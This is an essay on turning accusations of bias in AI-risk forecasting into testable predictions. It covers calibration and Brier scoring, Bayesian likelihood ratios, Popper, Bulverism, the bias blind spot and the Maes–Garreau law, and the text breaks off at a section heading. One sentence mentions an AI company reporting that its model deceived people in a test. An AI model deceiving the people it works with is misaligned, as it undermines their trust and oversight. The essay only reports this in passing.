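# Turning accusations of bias about AI forecasts into testable predictions

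## Accusations of bias about AI forecasts, and the records that could test them

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) concern what AI systems will be able to do, when, and with what consequences. The sharpest disagreement is over whether AI will kill most of humanity or permanently take control away from humans. The "concerned" give such an outcome a substantial probability, while "skeptics" give it a very low one. Most of the questions that divide them will have no answer for years, and in the meantime both sides put a good deal of effort into explaining why their opponents believe what they do.

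These explanations are often bias charges, meaning claims that someone's forecast comes from a psychological or social distortion rather than from the evidence. A bias is a tendency to err in a particular direction, so a single error or a disagreement with the accuser isn't enough to establish one. Whether anyone in the AI debate has such a tendency is a factual question, and forecasters leave records that can help answer it.

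### The charges

Andrew Ng, a machine learning researcher who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, wrote one of the fuller accusations of bias against people concerned about AI. His letter opened the Halloween issue of the company's newsletter, The Batch (2024), on October 30, and also appears on its own page as *The Psychology of AI Doom*.

The letter first describes incentives to make frightening claims about AI. Ng writes that companies that train large models have pushed governments to regulate their competitors heavily, and that a few entrepreneurs use the supposed dangers to interest investors, since a technology that could destroy the world must be worth a lot. He adds that frightening claims bring easy publicity. The letter then describes a psychological process in which someone makes a mild statement about danger, receives attention and praise, and makes a stronger one.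 After a few such steps, the person continues because of "commitment and consistency bias", a feeling of being obliged to stand by earlier statements. Ng reports having seen this happen, but does not say to whom or when.

David Shapiro, a YouTube commentator who writes as daveshap, made a similar charge in *Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence* in the spring of 2025. The piece responded to *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. Shapiro attributed such work mainly to negativity bias, a preference for bad news and dangerous ideas, but also to status. The physicist Max Tegmark and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton both became more famous after they began to warn about AI, and Shapiro argued that people in that position are liable to mistake a growing audience for a sign that they are right. Shapiro had once belonged to the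 AI safety movement and admitted feeling the same pull.

Skeptics face a different accusation, that they are in denial. In late 2025 the computer scientist Louis Rosenberg wrote, in VentureBeat's *AI denial is becoming an enterprise risk*, that talk of an AI bubble is "wishful thinking" and a "societal defense mechanism". He argued that people are in the first stage of grief over the prospect that humans will lose their place as the most capable thinkers on the planet. Mounk, in *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, called attempts to play down the coming upheaval "little more than cope". The campaign group PauseAI, which wants to halt the development of the most powerful systems, prefers the term normalcy bias, meaning a tendency to expect things to go on much as they are despite signs of a large change. PauseAI's *The difficult psychology of existential risk* illustrates it with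 office workers who shut down their computers before leaving the World Trade Center on September 11, 2001, and puts the share of people who show the bias in disasters at about 80%. Even if that figure is right, it describes people close to an immediate danger, and applying it to people estimating the probability of an event decades away would require further evidence.

Rosenberg and Mounk write mainly about people who doubt that AI is capable, who are not always the same people who doubt that it will end in catastrophe. Ng, for example, doubts that AI will cause extinction but is enthusiastic about the technology. *VET*, a framework for sorting public talk about AI (Morris, 2026), accordingly separates narratives of AI denial from those of AI normalcy, and both from hype and doom. The news site Mind Matters (2026) pointed out that Rosenberg's case against AI denialism named no actual denialist,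 which leaves no forecast to look up.

Critics accuse company leaders of being biased by financial interest. In *AI Risks* (October 2023), the security technologist Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders wrote that potential business revenue motivated some participants in the debate. The accusation has intensified in 2026, as AI companies have issued more dire warnings. In September, Richard Seymour argued in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that insiders who warn of extinction are really saying that their work is supremely important and demands unprecedented investment. Serazio (2026) made much the same case in Fortune three weeks later, in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*. Alexander (2026) replied within the week in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, and sorted the accusations by the motive they allege. Some accusers think the companies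 are advertising the power of their product. Others suspect the companies of distracting from present harms such as plagiarism and water use. The most popular theory, according to Alexander, is that the companies want rules that allow only a few large firms to build AI.

Both sides use several of these labels. Rosenberg attributes wishful thinking to people who say AI is a bubble, while Schneier and Sanders quote the historian David C. Brock, who calls fears of AI catastrophe "wishful worries", meaning problems it would be nice to have instead of the real ones. PauseAI holds that attachment to the familiar keeps people from fearing AI, but a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, suggests that people fear AI partly because of status quo bias, the habit of overvaluing what one already has. Shapiro has made both kinds of accusation. He first attributed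 negativity bias to people concerned about AI. Nine months later, in January 2026, *Why The Singularity Suddenly Feels Real* (daveshap, 2026) attributed most people's failure to see how fast AI is moving to normalcy bias. The two essays are consistent, since AI could advance quickly without doing great harm. But if a label can be applied as easily to a high forecast as to a low one, it gives no reason to prefer either.

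### Three things a charge may mean

Someone who says that a forecast comes from fear, denial or greed may mean that the forecast is wrong, or that the forecaster is biased and repeatedly errs in the same direction. They may instead mean that a particular mental process, such as anxiety or the wish for praise, produced the forecast. Accusers easily move from one of these claims to another, but evidence for one does not necessarily support the others.

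If a forecaster gives an 80% chance to some AI milestone arriving by the end of 2026 and it does not arrive, that miss alone does not show that the forecaster is biased. One in five of the events to which a good forecaster gives 80% should fail to happen. Bias is a tendency, so detecting it requires a series of forecasts.

Suppose a person has made a run of forecasts, and the milestones nearly always come later than predicted. That is a bias in the plain sense of the word, but the record doesn't show its cause. Anxiety could produce this pattern, but so could a habit of taking company announcements at face value, or a mistaken assumption about how fast computing power grows, which would shift every date in the same direction. To single out anxiety, a researcher would have to measure it and find that more anxious forecasters make larger errors.

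Arguing in the other direction, from cause to error, is no easier. PauseAI quotes Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, as saying that he came late to worrying about it because "I didn't want to think too much about it". This is better evidence of a mental process than most accusations of bias offer, since it comes from the person concerned, though he was recalling it after changing his mind. But it isn't evidence about whether AI is dangerous, because people can avoid a frightening thought whether or not it is true. The post *5 psychological reasons for dismissing x-risks from AGI* acknowledges that there are also rational arguments for dismissing the existential risks of human-level AI.

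Alexander answers the sales-pitch theory mostly with fairly good evidence about what causes the warnings. If money produced them, people without a financial interest should be less worried. Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation, in which over half gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. He adds that the company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. This suggests that people can reach the belief without a financial interest. Alexander's conclusion that the corporate-motive stories are all "clearly false" goes somewhat further than this evidence supports, because money might still make some executives warn more loudly or change their minds more slowly. The survey also cannot establish that the warnings are correct, since the researchers could share a mistake.

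Financial motives can also lead people to state forecasts they don't believe. If an executive privately thinks that extinction is very unlikely but says otherwise to impress investors, the executive is being dishonest but may have perfectly sound judgment. Forecasting records contain only the probabilities that people state, so they cannot be used to distinguish a distorted belief from an insincere statement.

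Knowing that a speaker has an interest at stake justifies giving less weight to the speaker's unsupported word, but it doesn't weaken the speaker's arguments. Ng seems to agree. After a page about motives, he concedes that those behind any specific person's actions "are hard to guess", and says he would rather argue about policies on their merits.

### Resolved forecasts, revisions and responses

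Three kinds of record allow a better test of bias than guessing at motives. The most direct is a set of resolved forecasts, meaning forecasts whose outcomes are now known. To be useful, each forecast needs a probability, a deadline and an event defined clearly enough that both sides would agree on whether it happened. Resolved forecasts can reveal errors and, if there are enough of them, a bias, but they can't settle the forecast that people care about most. If someone gives a 10% chance of human extinction by 2100, nothing that happens before 2100 can show that the estimate was too high, and if extinction does happen, no one will be alive to score the forecast. The available evidence is about nearer events, and it applies to the extinction forecast only to the extent that the same habits of judgment produced both.

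A forecast revision is the change in one person's or group's forecast of the same event between two dates. Revisions are useful for questions that take a long time to resolve, because they are available long before the event. They are also relevant to several of the accusations. For instance, Ng's account of praise and commitment implies that people who receive attention for their warnings will revise their forecasts toward greater alarm.

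The condition that the person and the event stay the same is easy to neglect. In *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, Bregman accuses AI skeptics of moving the goalposts as climate deniers did. In this account, skeptics first said AI was a "stochastic parrot" that only imitates, then that it could pass tests but no serious business used it, and then that businesses used it but the economics did not add up. Bregman attributes the whole sequence to skeptics as a group, but it shows a retreat only if the same person took each position in turn.

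Records of how people respond to arguments or news come closest to showing the mental process behind a forecast. Researchers can record a person's forecast, present an argument or wait for an event, and ask again. If Rosenberg is right about denial, strong new evidence of what AI can do should move skeptics less than it would move people with nothing to fear from AI. These records are also the hardest to interpret, because a person may keep the same forecast out of stubbornness or because they already expected the news.

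### How to score ten forecasts

Forecasters judge resolved forecasts first by calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match frequencies. Of the events to which someone gives a 70% chance, about 70% should happen. Suppose there are ten questions, each about whether AI will reach some milestone by a certain date, and seven resolve yes. Forecaster A, who gave 70% to all ten, is perfectly calibrated on this set.

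The Brier score measures accuracy as the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. Lower is better, and 0 is perfect. For A, each yes adds (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 and each no adds (0 − 0.7)² = 0.49, so the score is (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.21.

Calibration does not measure how well a forecaster tells one question from another, and A made no attempt to do so. A forecaster who gave 90% to the seven milestones that arrived and 20% to the three that did not would score (7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.04) / 10 = 0.019, which is far better than A's score.

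Two other forecasters, B and C, did worse than A. B gave 90% to every question and scored (7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.25. C gave 50% to every question, so the gap was always 0.5 and the score was 0.5² = 0.25. Their Brier scores are identical, even though B looks like an enthusiast and C like a doubter. A test for bias therefore needs the signed gap, the average forecast minus the share of events that happened, which is +0.2 for B (20 percentage points too high) and −0.2 for C (20 points too low).

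Ten questions are enough to calculate a forecaster's error but too few to show bias. Suppose ten independent events each have a 70% chance of happening. There is about a 15% chance that five or fewer will happen, and about a 15% chance that nine or more will. So a forecaster who gives exactly the right probability will appear to be off by 20 points or more on roughly three such sets in ten. Questions about AI are also seldom independent. One year of unexpectedly fast progress can settle several of them the same way, so a list of fifty may hold much less information than fifty independent questions would.

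### Who keeps the records

The Forecasting Research Institute runs tournaments and surveys that compare the forecasts of AI experts with those of superforecasters, people who were consistently accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions. Metaculus is a website where anyone can post probabilities on public questions, and it scores them once the outcomes are known. Epoch AI, a research group, tracks the computing power behind AI systems and their benchmark results, and others can check many forecasts against its data.

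The evaluator METR supplies another measure, the time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI model can complete at a given success rate. Length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a two-hour time horizon at a 50% success rate completes about half of the tasks that take such a person two hours. According to figures Bregman quotes, the horizon for coding tasks rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to 12 hours in early 2026. Forecasters who expect fast progress and those who expect a slowdown can both use this measure to commit to a number and a date.

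The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, publishes forecasts and revises them in public. It also argues with its critics at length. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* collects debates between two of its members, Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, and the skeptics Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan.

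## Why an accusation that fits every outcome proves nothing, and how to repair it

Forecast records can count against a charge of bias only if the charge rules something out, and many charges don't. Suppose a skeptic who gives AI catastrophe a 1% chance sees an impressive new model and stays at 1%. An accuser can attribute this to normalcy bias. If the skeptic moves to 5% instead, the accuser can say the normalcy bias is wearing off. Similarly, when concerned forecasters revise their dates for advanced AI, an accuser can attribute an earlier date to panic and a later one to saving face.

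### The man who drowns a child and the man who tries to save one

The philosopher Karl Popper gave the best-known description of this problem. In *Science* (1957), the printed version of a 1953 lecture, he recalled working in Vienna in 1919 with the psychologist Alfred Adler, whose theory centered on feelings of inferiority. Popper once described to him a child's case that did not seem to fit the theory. Adler readily explained it by inferiority feelings, although he had never seen the child. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that Adler would presumably now add this case to the thousand.

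Popper suspected that the earlier thousand cases had been no sounder than this one. To show why, he imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who dies trying to save a child. In Adler's terms, both men felt inferior and needed to prove their daring, the first by committing a crime and the second by attempting a rescue. Sigmund Freud's theory could explain them just as easily, attributing the murder to repression and the rescue to sublimation (turning a forbidden impulse to some admirable use). Popper could not think of any human behavior that either theory would fail to explain. He came to see this as a weakness of the theories, though their admirers considered it the best argument for them.

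Einstein's theory of gravity, by contrast, implied that stars close to the sun would appear slightly out of place, which astronomers can check during an eclipse. Before Einstein, everyone would have expected no such effect, and if Arthur Eddington's eclipse expedition of 1919 had clearly found none, the theory would have been refuted. Popper called such predictions risky, and held that a theory gains support only when a risky prediction comes true.

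Popper also noticed that believers in the all-explaining theories attributed disbelief to class interest, or to repressions that still needed analysis. The theories therefore gave believers a ready-made charge of bias against critics, and believers took criticism as further confirmation.

### The arithmetic of a suspicion

Hardly anything a forecaster does would refute a bias charge outright, so Popper's point is easier to use in terms of probability. In *Absence of Evidence*, the data scientist Allen Downey gives the usual definition of evidence, which is that an observation supports a hypothesis if it would be more likely under that hypothesis than under the alternative. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the charge is true, divided by its probability if the charge is false. A ratio above 1 supports the charge, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of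 exactly 1 should leave belief in the charge unchanged.

Take a reader who thinks there is a 30% chance that a certain forecaster is biased toward alarm. The reader then notices that the forecaster keeps calling the problem urgent. Suppose 90% of biased forecasters with these views would do that, and 90% of unbiased ones would too. The new probability of bias is

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.27 / 0.90 = 30%.

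The reader is still at 30%, and a thousand more observations like this one would not change that, which is the arithmetic behind Popper's joke to Adler. The observation is tempting to count as evidence because the accuser predicted it with 90% confidence and was right.

Now suppose that the accuser makes a sharper prediction. The forecaster has given a 70% chance to each of ten independent AI milestones, and the accuser predicts that six or fewer will happen. If the forecaster is unbiased and 70% is the right figure, there is about a 35% chance of this. If the forecaster habitually says 70% when the right figure is about 57%, the chance is about 70%. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.7 / 0.35 = 2. If six or fewer milestones happen, the probability of bias rises to

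(0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.35) = 0.21 / 0.455 ≈ 46%.

If seven or more happen, the prediction has failed, and the probability of bias falls to

(0.3 × 0.3) / (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.65) = 0.09 / 0.545 ≈ 16.5%.

One success leaves the reader slightly short of even odds, so this is not a powerful test. But three successes in a row, on independent sets of questions, would raise the 30% to about 77%.

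### Why a denial cannot confirm the charge

Before the milestones resolve, the reader should expect the accuser's prediction to succeed with probability 0.455 and to fail with probability 0.545. Weighting the two possible conclusions by these probabilities gives 0.455 × 46.2% + 0.545 × 16.5% = 30%, which is where the reader started. This is no accident of the numbers. For any charge H and any observation E,

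P(H) = P(H|E) × P(E) + P(H|not E) × P(not E).

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, named the rule and drew the consequence that matters here. If observing E would raise the probability of the charge, then failing to observe E has to lower it. (Applied to one person's successive forecasts, the rule becomes the martingale property, which provides a test of revisions.)

Yudkowsky's example comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and published an attack on the trials in 1631. Spee reported that a woman was judged guilty if she had led a bad life, and also if she had led a good one, because witches pretend to be virtuous. Fear in prison proved her guilt, and so did a lack of fear, because witches put on a bold front. People at a single trial heard only one inference from each pair, which might sound reasonable, but Spee had attended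 enough trials to hear both. Readers of arguments about AI are usually in the position of someone at a single trial. They see an accuser explain why a forecaster's latest move is typical of a frightened person, but never learn what the accuser would have said about the opposite move.

The word "denial" makes the mistake especially easy, because people who think the accusation is false can only say so by denying it. Suppose that 10% of biased forecasters would admit the bias when asked, and that 2% of unbiased ones would wrongly confess to it. If the probability of bias starts at 30%, an admission raises it to about 68% and a denial lowers it to about 28%. A denial is weak evidence because nearly everyone denies being biased, but it still favors the forecaster. An accuser who thinks that denials confirm the charge must accept that admissions weaken it. Yoshua Bengio's remark that he had not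 wanted to think too much about the dangers of AI would then be a reason to believe that he had been thinking about them.

People can take this rule too far. Demski (2019), in *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence*, points out that it applies to the average change in belief, which depends on size as well as direction. In the example just given, the reader can legitimately be about 96% sure that asking the forecaster will lower the suspicion, because the likely decrease is tiny and the unlikely increase is large. Demski adds that the alternative to an observation is often silence, rather than the opposite observation. Most forecasters have never discussed their own biases in public, so even if a rare confession is strong evidence for a charge, its absence is only very weak evidence against it.

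### A list of signs that sincere people would also show

In 2026 a reader posting as BankerAtLarge made an unusually clear version of the accusation that people concerned about AI are after status and money. The comment appeared in the newsletter of Human Progress, a website about improvements in human welfare, under an essay that likened fear of AI to the pessimism of the horror writer H. P. Lovecraft. BankerAtLarge asks what would be different about the "AI extinction movement" if its main motives were status, funding, institutional growth and influence. BankerAtLarge would expect catastrophic predictions, demands for global governance, calls for international regulation, growing NGOs and think tanks, conferences, policy networks and a constant emphasis on urgency, and says this already describes much of the movement.

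The question is a good one, but a likelihood ratio needs two probabilities, and the list bears only on how likely these signs are if the movement wants status and money. The other probability is how likely they are if its members sincerely believe that AI might kill everyone. Sincere believers would predict catastrophe because they expect it. They would ask for global governance and international regulation because a ban in one country would leave companies elsewhere free to build the same systems. They would need organizations, money, conferences and government contacts to get any of this, and they would say that the matter was urgent. Astronomers who thought they had found an asteroid on course for Earth would do all of these things, even if they had miscalculated its orbit.

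The ratio for each sign is therefore close to 1, though perhaps not exactly 1, since someone who lives off donations may have a little more reason to stress urgency. If 95% of status-seekers and 90% of sincere people would stress urgency, seeing someone do it raises a 30% suspicion of status-seeking to 31%. Seven independent signs of this strength would raise it to about 38%. But these signs are not independent, because an organization that grows will naturally hold more conferences and join more policy networks.

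BankerAtLarge concedes that the list "does not prove bad faith" and concludes that people should judge the arguments on evidence rather than "presumed virtue". This is fair. If sincere people and status-seekers behave alike in these respects, the behavior isn't evidence of either sincerity or bad faith.

To tell the motives apart, an accuser has to find a situation in which they lead to different behavior. Suppose a large donor stops paying for work on extinction and starts paying for work on unemployment. If money produces the forecasts, people who depend on that donor should soon give extinction a lower probability and mass unemployment a higher one. Sincere people should mostly keep their forecasts and complain about the donor.

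### Bulverism

In 1941 C. S. Lewis, the novelist and Christian writer, described the habit of explaining why an opponent is wrong before showing that he is wrong. In a passage reprinted by Futility Closet (2023), Lewis imagines a man who has done his accounts and believes he has a large bank balance, and someone else who wonders whether this is wishful thinking. Lewis says the only way to find out is to work through the sum, and that examining the man's psychology will never settle it. If the sum is wrong, it may then be interesting to ask why he got it wrong.

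Lewis called the habit Bulverism, after an imaginary Ezekiel Bulver who discovered it at age five. Bulver's father said that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and his mother answered, "Oh you say that because you are a man." The father was right, and he would still have been right even if being a man explained why he held that opinion.

The advice works well when there is a calculation to check. Someone who claims that computing power will grow tenfold in two years can show the calculation, and a critic who finds a mistake in it can ignore the person's psychology. The probability of extinction by 2100 is harder to check. Both sides have arguments, but there is no agreed way to calculate a number from them, and much of the difference between a forecast of 1% and one of 20% comes from judgment that forecasters cannot fully write down. Readers have to take some of that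 judgment on trust, so Lewis's remark that psychology can never settle anything is too strong for this situation. Readers have reason to ask whether a forecaster is biased, just as a lender who has only a customer's word for a bank balance has reason to ask whether the customer is prone to wishful thinking.

### Four ways to argue that someone is biased

The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne examined when such distrust is reasonable in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)* (2015). In his account, an accuser must give reasons to think that someone is biased about a particular proposition before concluding that the person's word on it deserves less confidence. Establishing the bias is the harder part, and Ballantyne describes four strategies that people use to do it.

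Ballantyne calls one argument for attributing bias to an opponent "dogmatic dismissal". A skeptic might reason that AI will not cause extinction, so someone who thinks it will is mistaken. Since that person has read the same papers, is just as clever and has not made a mere slip, the mistake must come from a bias. A concerned person can use the same argument with the opening claim reversed. This explicit form of Bulverism is circular because it assumes that the accuser is right about AI, which is the point in dispute. Ballantyne objects that it would work against any opponent, including people who know far more than the accuser, so nobody who used it would ever need to change their mind.

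A better strategy for supporting an accusation of bias is to point to evidence so strong that it compels belief. Ballantyne borrows the example of the Flat Earth Society, whose members have seen photographs of the Earth from space and still believe it is flat, so something other than the evidence must explain their belief. An accuser could say much the same of a person who has watched AI systems write working computer code and still denies that they can. Some accusations of denial about AI's abilities may therefore be justified. The strategy doesn't help in the argument about extinction, because neither side has evidence that strong.

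Someone using the strategy of self-exculpation reasons, "One of us is biased, and it isn't me, so it must be you." Ballantyne finds this reasoning in a philosopher who wrote candidly that he thought he had more self-knowledge than many of his colleagues. The reasoning works only if people can tell whether they are biased themselves, and psychologists have found reasons to doubt that they can.

### The bias blind spot

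The bias blind spot is the tendency to see more bias in other people than in oneself. *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2022) measured it in 653 Canadian and American adults. Participants read short descriptions of seven biases, such as favoring evidence for what one already believes. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they and the average survey respondent each showed these biases. They gave the average respondent about 4.7 and themselves 4.2, a difference of 0.45 standard deviations. In a second experiment, with 404 people and six biases, the ratings were 4.84 and 4.36. Some participants may well have been less biased than average, but the whole group cannot have been less biased than its own average member.

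Mandel and colleagues doubted that this was entirely a failure of self-knowledge. The descriptions told participants that people in general show these tendencies, which gave anyone who believed them a reason to rate the average respondent highly, but no equally direct reason to rate themselves highly. If this explains the gap, ratings of others should mostly fall above the middle of the scale, and ratings of oneself should vary more. Both predictions held. In the first experiment, 74% of participants rated others above the midpoint on average, and only about 50% rated themselves above it. The wording of the questions may therefore produce a good part of the effect. The second experiment also tested whether participants showed the six biases. For five of the six, the size of a person's blind spot had no detectable relation to how biased that person was, which suggests that thinking oneself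 less biased than others is a poor guide to whether one is.

Ballantyne compares the accuser to a pilot in a small plane above 10,000 feet. The pilot knows that thin air can impair people's judgment without their noticing, so the pilot can't rely on feeling clear-headed and needs an oxygen detector. For a forecaster, the closest equivalent is a record of scored forecasts, because it doesn't depend on how objective the forecaster feels.

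Disagreement also makes people suspect bias whether or not there is any. *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder* (Pronin, Gilovich and Ross, 2004) attributes this to naive realism, the conviction that one sees things as they are. People who believe this expect any reasonable person with the same information to agree with them. When someone doesn't, they look for the explanation in that person's character, interests or biases. If this is right, skeptics would call concerned people anxious, and concerned people would accuse skeptics of denial, even if everyone involved were unbiased, so how often people make these accusations is poor evidence that they are true.

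### What it takes to attribute a biasing factor

Ballantyne's remaining strategy is the most useful one for AI forecasts. The accuser names a factor that tends to bias judgments about the proposition, and shows that it applies to the person. Ballantyne takes an example from the philosopher David Christensen. At a music contest for high-school students, you think that Kirsten played much better than Aksel. The man in the next seat thinks the opposite, and you then learn that he is Aksel's father. You can discount his opinion because you know that parents are partial to their children. You don't have to assume that your own opinion is correct, so the reasoning isn't circular.

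Ballantyne then supposes that Aksel's father is a professional judge of such contests, with special training in avoiding partiality toward his own students. This training is a counteracting factor that may cancel his bias as a father, so you no longer have good reason to dismiss him. The accuser must therefore know of no such factor. But an accuser who never looks for one will always meet that condition, so Ballantyne also requires an adequate search.

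It is easy to establish that an AI executive owns shares in the company, but less clear how the shares affect the executive's judgments about extinction. An owner has a motive to exaggerate what the technology can do, but also a motive to play down its dangers, which frighten customers and invite regulation. If the accuser uses the shares to explain a high forecast from one executive and a low forecast from another, the explanation fits opposite outcomes, as Adler's appeal to feelings of inferiority did. The accuser should also look for counteracting factors, such as a long public record of accurate forecasts, or evidence that the executive held the same opinion before owning any shares.

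Common sense about motives is only partly reliable. Pronin and colleagues review studies in which people overestimated how much payment would influence prospective blood donors. In an experiment they also describe, students predicted that self-interest would affect how many flowers their peers bought for a charity, but would hardly affect their own purchases. They were roughly right about their peers but wrong about themselves. So it can be reasonable to suspect that money affects other people's judgment, but accusers should check whether the same factor applies to them. If it does, it is a reason to doubt both sides. Shapiro's warning about growing audiences, for instance, applies to YouTube commentators too.

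### What follows once a bias is proven

Suppose everyone agrees that a forecaster is biased toward alarm. Discounting the forecaster's word does not make the opposite view more likely than it was before the forecaster spoke. Similarly, when you learn that the man beside you praising how Aksel played is his father, you go back to roughly the opinion you had before he spoke, rather than concluding that Aksel played even worse than you thought.

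If readers know the size of a forecaster's bias, they can correct for it instead of ignoring the forecaster. Someone who reliably gives probabilities 20 points too high is still quite informative to a reader who subtracts 20 points. Readers can't make this correction from a label such as "doomer" or "denialist", which is one reason to prefer a measured error.

Arguments need different treatment from testimony. Demski once believed that the right response to a clever and partisan arguer was to ignore the arguments and consider only what caused the person to hold the view. Demski gave this up because it would require listeners to ignore a valid mathematical proof if the mathematician had only ever wanted to prove the theorem and never looked for a counterexample. It is better to ask how good a case such a person could have made by selecting favorable evidence, and to compare that with the case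 they made. A case stronger than expected should still persuade, while a weaker one can even count against the conclusion. So when an AI company reports that its new model deceived people in a test, readers may assume that the company chose a striking example, but the company's motives hardly matter once outside researchers run the same test and get the same result.

### A repair in six steps

An accuser can make most vague charges testable. One such charge is that praise and attention push people toward alarm. Andrew Ng and Shapiro both made versions of it without saying what would show them to be wrong.

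1. Name the people. "The AI extinction movement" has no forecasting record. The accuser needs a list with a rule for who is on it, such as everyone who published dated probabilities for AI milestones in 2024 and also appeared in the news to warn about AI. The rule has to come before anyone looks at the results, or the accuser will be tempted to choose the people who did worst.

2. Name the biasing factor in a form that someone can measure. "Status" is too loose. Growth in a person's number of subscribers, or in the number of times newspapers quote them, would do.

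3. State the direction of the error. Here the charge implies that people whose audience grew will give probabilities that are too high for alarming milestones. If they turn out to be too low, the accuser may not reinterpret that as overcompensation.

4. Choose a comparison group. The natural one consists of people who were equally worried at the start and whose audience stayed small. Without them, the accuser may discover that well-known worriers gave probabilities 10 points too high and never learn that obscure worriers did the same. The comparison group also supplies the lower half of the likelihood ratio, because it shows how often the error occurs without the biasing factor.

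5. State the best rival explanation and find an observation that would distinguish it from the charge. In this case newspapers may simply prefer to quote people who are already alarmed, so that alarm produces attention and not the other way round. The order of events helps here. If attention causes the bias, forecasts should become more extreme after the audience grows, and by more than they do in the comparison group over the same months.

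6. Say which result would make the accuser withdraw. Popper insisted that the people testing a theory must agree beforehand on what would refute it, and complained that psychoanalysts had never done so. The accuser might promise to drop the charge if, over a hundred resolved questions, the well-known forecasters' average error is less than 5 points higher than that of the obscure ones.

The accuser's opponents should also agree to the last of these steps, since otherwise they will find fault with the test when the result goes against them. The test will not reveal what anyone was thinking. But if it succeeds, the accuser will have shown that people with a particular factor in their lives make larger errors in a particular direction than similar people without it. Few accusations about AI forecasts have come close to showing that.

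### The objection that a vague charge may still be true

An accusation of bias can be true even if it is hard to test. People were anxious, greedy and complacent long before anyone tested them for it. Popper made the same point about Freud and Adler, much of whose work he thought was important and would probably find a place one day in a testable psychology. In the arithmetic above, an observation with a likelihood ratio of 1 left the suspicion at 30%. People who face a vague accusation therefore can't take its vagueness as proof that they are unbiased. The accuser can keep whatever suspicion they had good reason for at the start, but can't cite behavior that would have occurred without the bias as a reason to increase it.

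A hunch may also be good enough for some purposes. Ballantyne points out that nobody has time to check everything they hear, and that judging a source to be biased is a quick way to decide what to set aside. A reader who suspects a commentator of exaggerating for attention can reasonably read someone else first. But publishing that suspicion as an explanation of why the commentator is wrong about AI requires more than a hunch.

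A harder version of the objection is that some biases have opposite effects on different people. Anxiety might make one person dwell on a danger and another refuse to think about it, so someone who blames anxiety for both high and low forecasts isn't necessarily being evasive. But if anxiety works this way, anxious people should give more extreme probabilities than calm people at both ends of the scale, which a researcher could check. The accuser also can no longer use anxiety to explain why people concerned about AI in particular are wrong, because it would apply equally to the most confident skeptics.

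## Do people predict AI just in time to save their own lives?

According to the Maes–Garreau law, people who hope advanced AI will save them from dying expect it to arrive shortly before they would otherwise die. This accusation of bias is usually made against enthusiasts. It attributes their predictions to their age, which is much easier to look up than anxiety or greed.

### Pattie Maes's lost survey

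Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of Wired magazine, described in *The Maes-Garreau Point* (The Technium, 2007) how Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, noticed that some of her colleagues hoped to live forever by copying their minds into computers. They thought the first AI more intelligent than humans would quickly work out how to do this "uploading", at a moment they called the Singularity, so they only had to stay alive until then. For a talk in Austria in 1993, Maes looked up people who had publicly predicted uploading and compared their dates with the years in which they would turn 70. According to her colleague Rodney Brooks, the two matched for every one of them.

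Maes did not write up the talk or keep the data, so nobody can check how many people she included or how close the matches were. Even a perfect match might not show that age influenced the predictions. If most of these people were about 40 and expected uploading in about 30 years, most of the dates would fall near their seventieth birthdays anyway. A survey can rule this out only if it includes people of widely different ages.

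Kelly tried to replace the lost data by collecting every prediction of the Singularity he could find, along with the predictors' birth dates. Half of the predictions dated the Singularity before the predictor's death, assuming everybody lives to 100. Kelly also drew on the journalist Joel Garreau, who thought people tend to predict that any technology that seems achievable will arrive within their own lifetimes. The law Kelly named after Maes and Garreau holds that most favorable predictions about technology will come due before the predictor dies. His own chart hardly supports it, because only half of the predictions fit, and almost any prediction by a 40-year-old would fit if that person is assumed to live another 60 years.

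Besides the wish to escape death, Kelly also suggested that people struggle to imagine the world after they die, and so predict that all big changes will come before then. The baby boomers, born around 1950, should mostly be dead by 2040, which Kelly gave as the average predicted date of the Singularity. But he noted that forecasters also expected China's economy to overtake America's in 2040, and the world's population to peak at about the same time. Neither event would save anyone's life, so the wish for immortality cannot explain those dates. A failure of imagination might explain them, but it should affect predictions of feared events as much as hoped-for ones.

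### A strong and a weak version

Under the strong version of the law, people predict that AI will arrive near the end of their own lives. If people expect to live to 80, a 30-year-old should predict AI in about 50 years and a 60-year-old in about 20. Each extra year of age should shorten the predicted wait by a year, and the correlation between age and waiting time should be close to −1.

The weak version requires only that the predicted date fall before the predictor's death. This is easy to satisfy, since anyone under 60 who says "in 20 years" does so. A researcher who counts the predictions that fit therefore also needs to estimate how many would fit if age made no difference. They can do this by pairing each person's predicted wait with the age of someone else chosen at random. If the real pairs fit no more often than the random ones, the predictions don't support the law.

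### Testing the strong version

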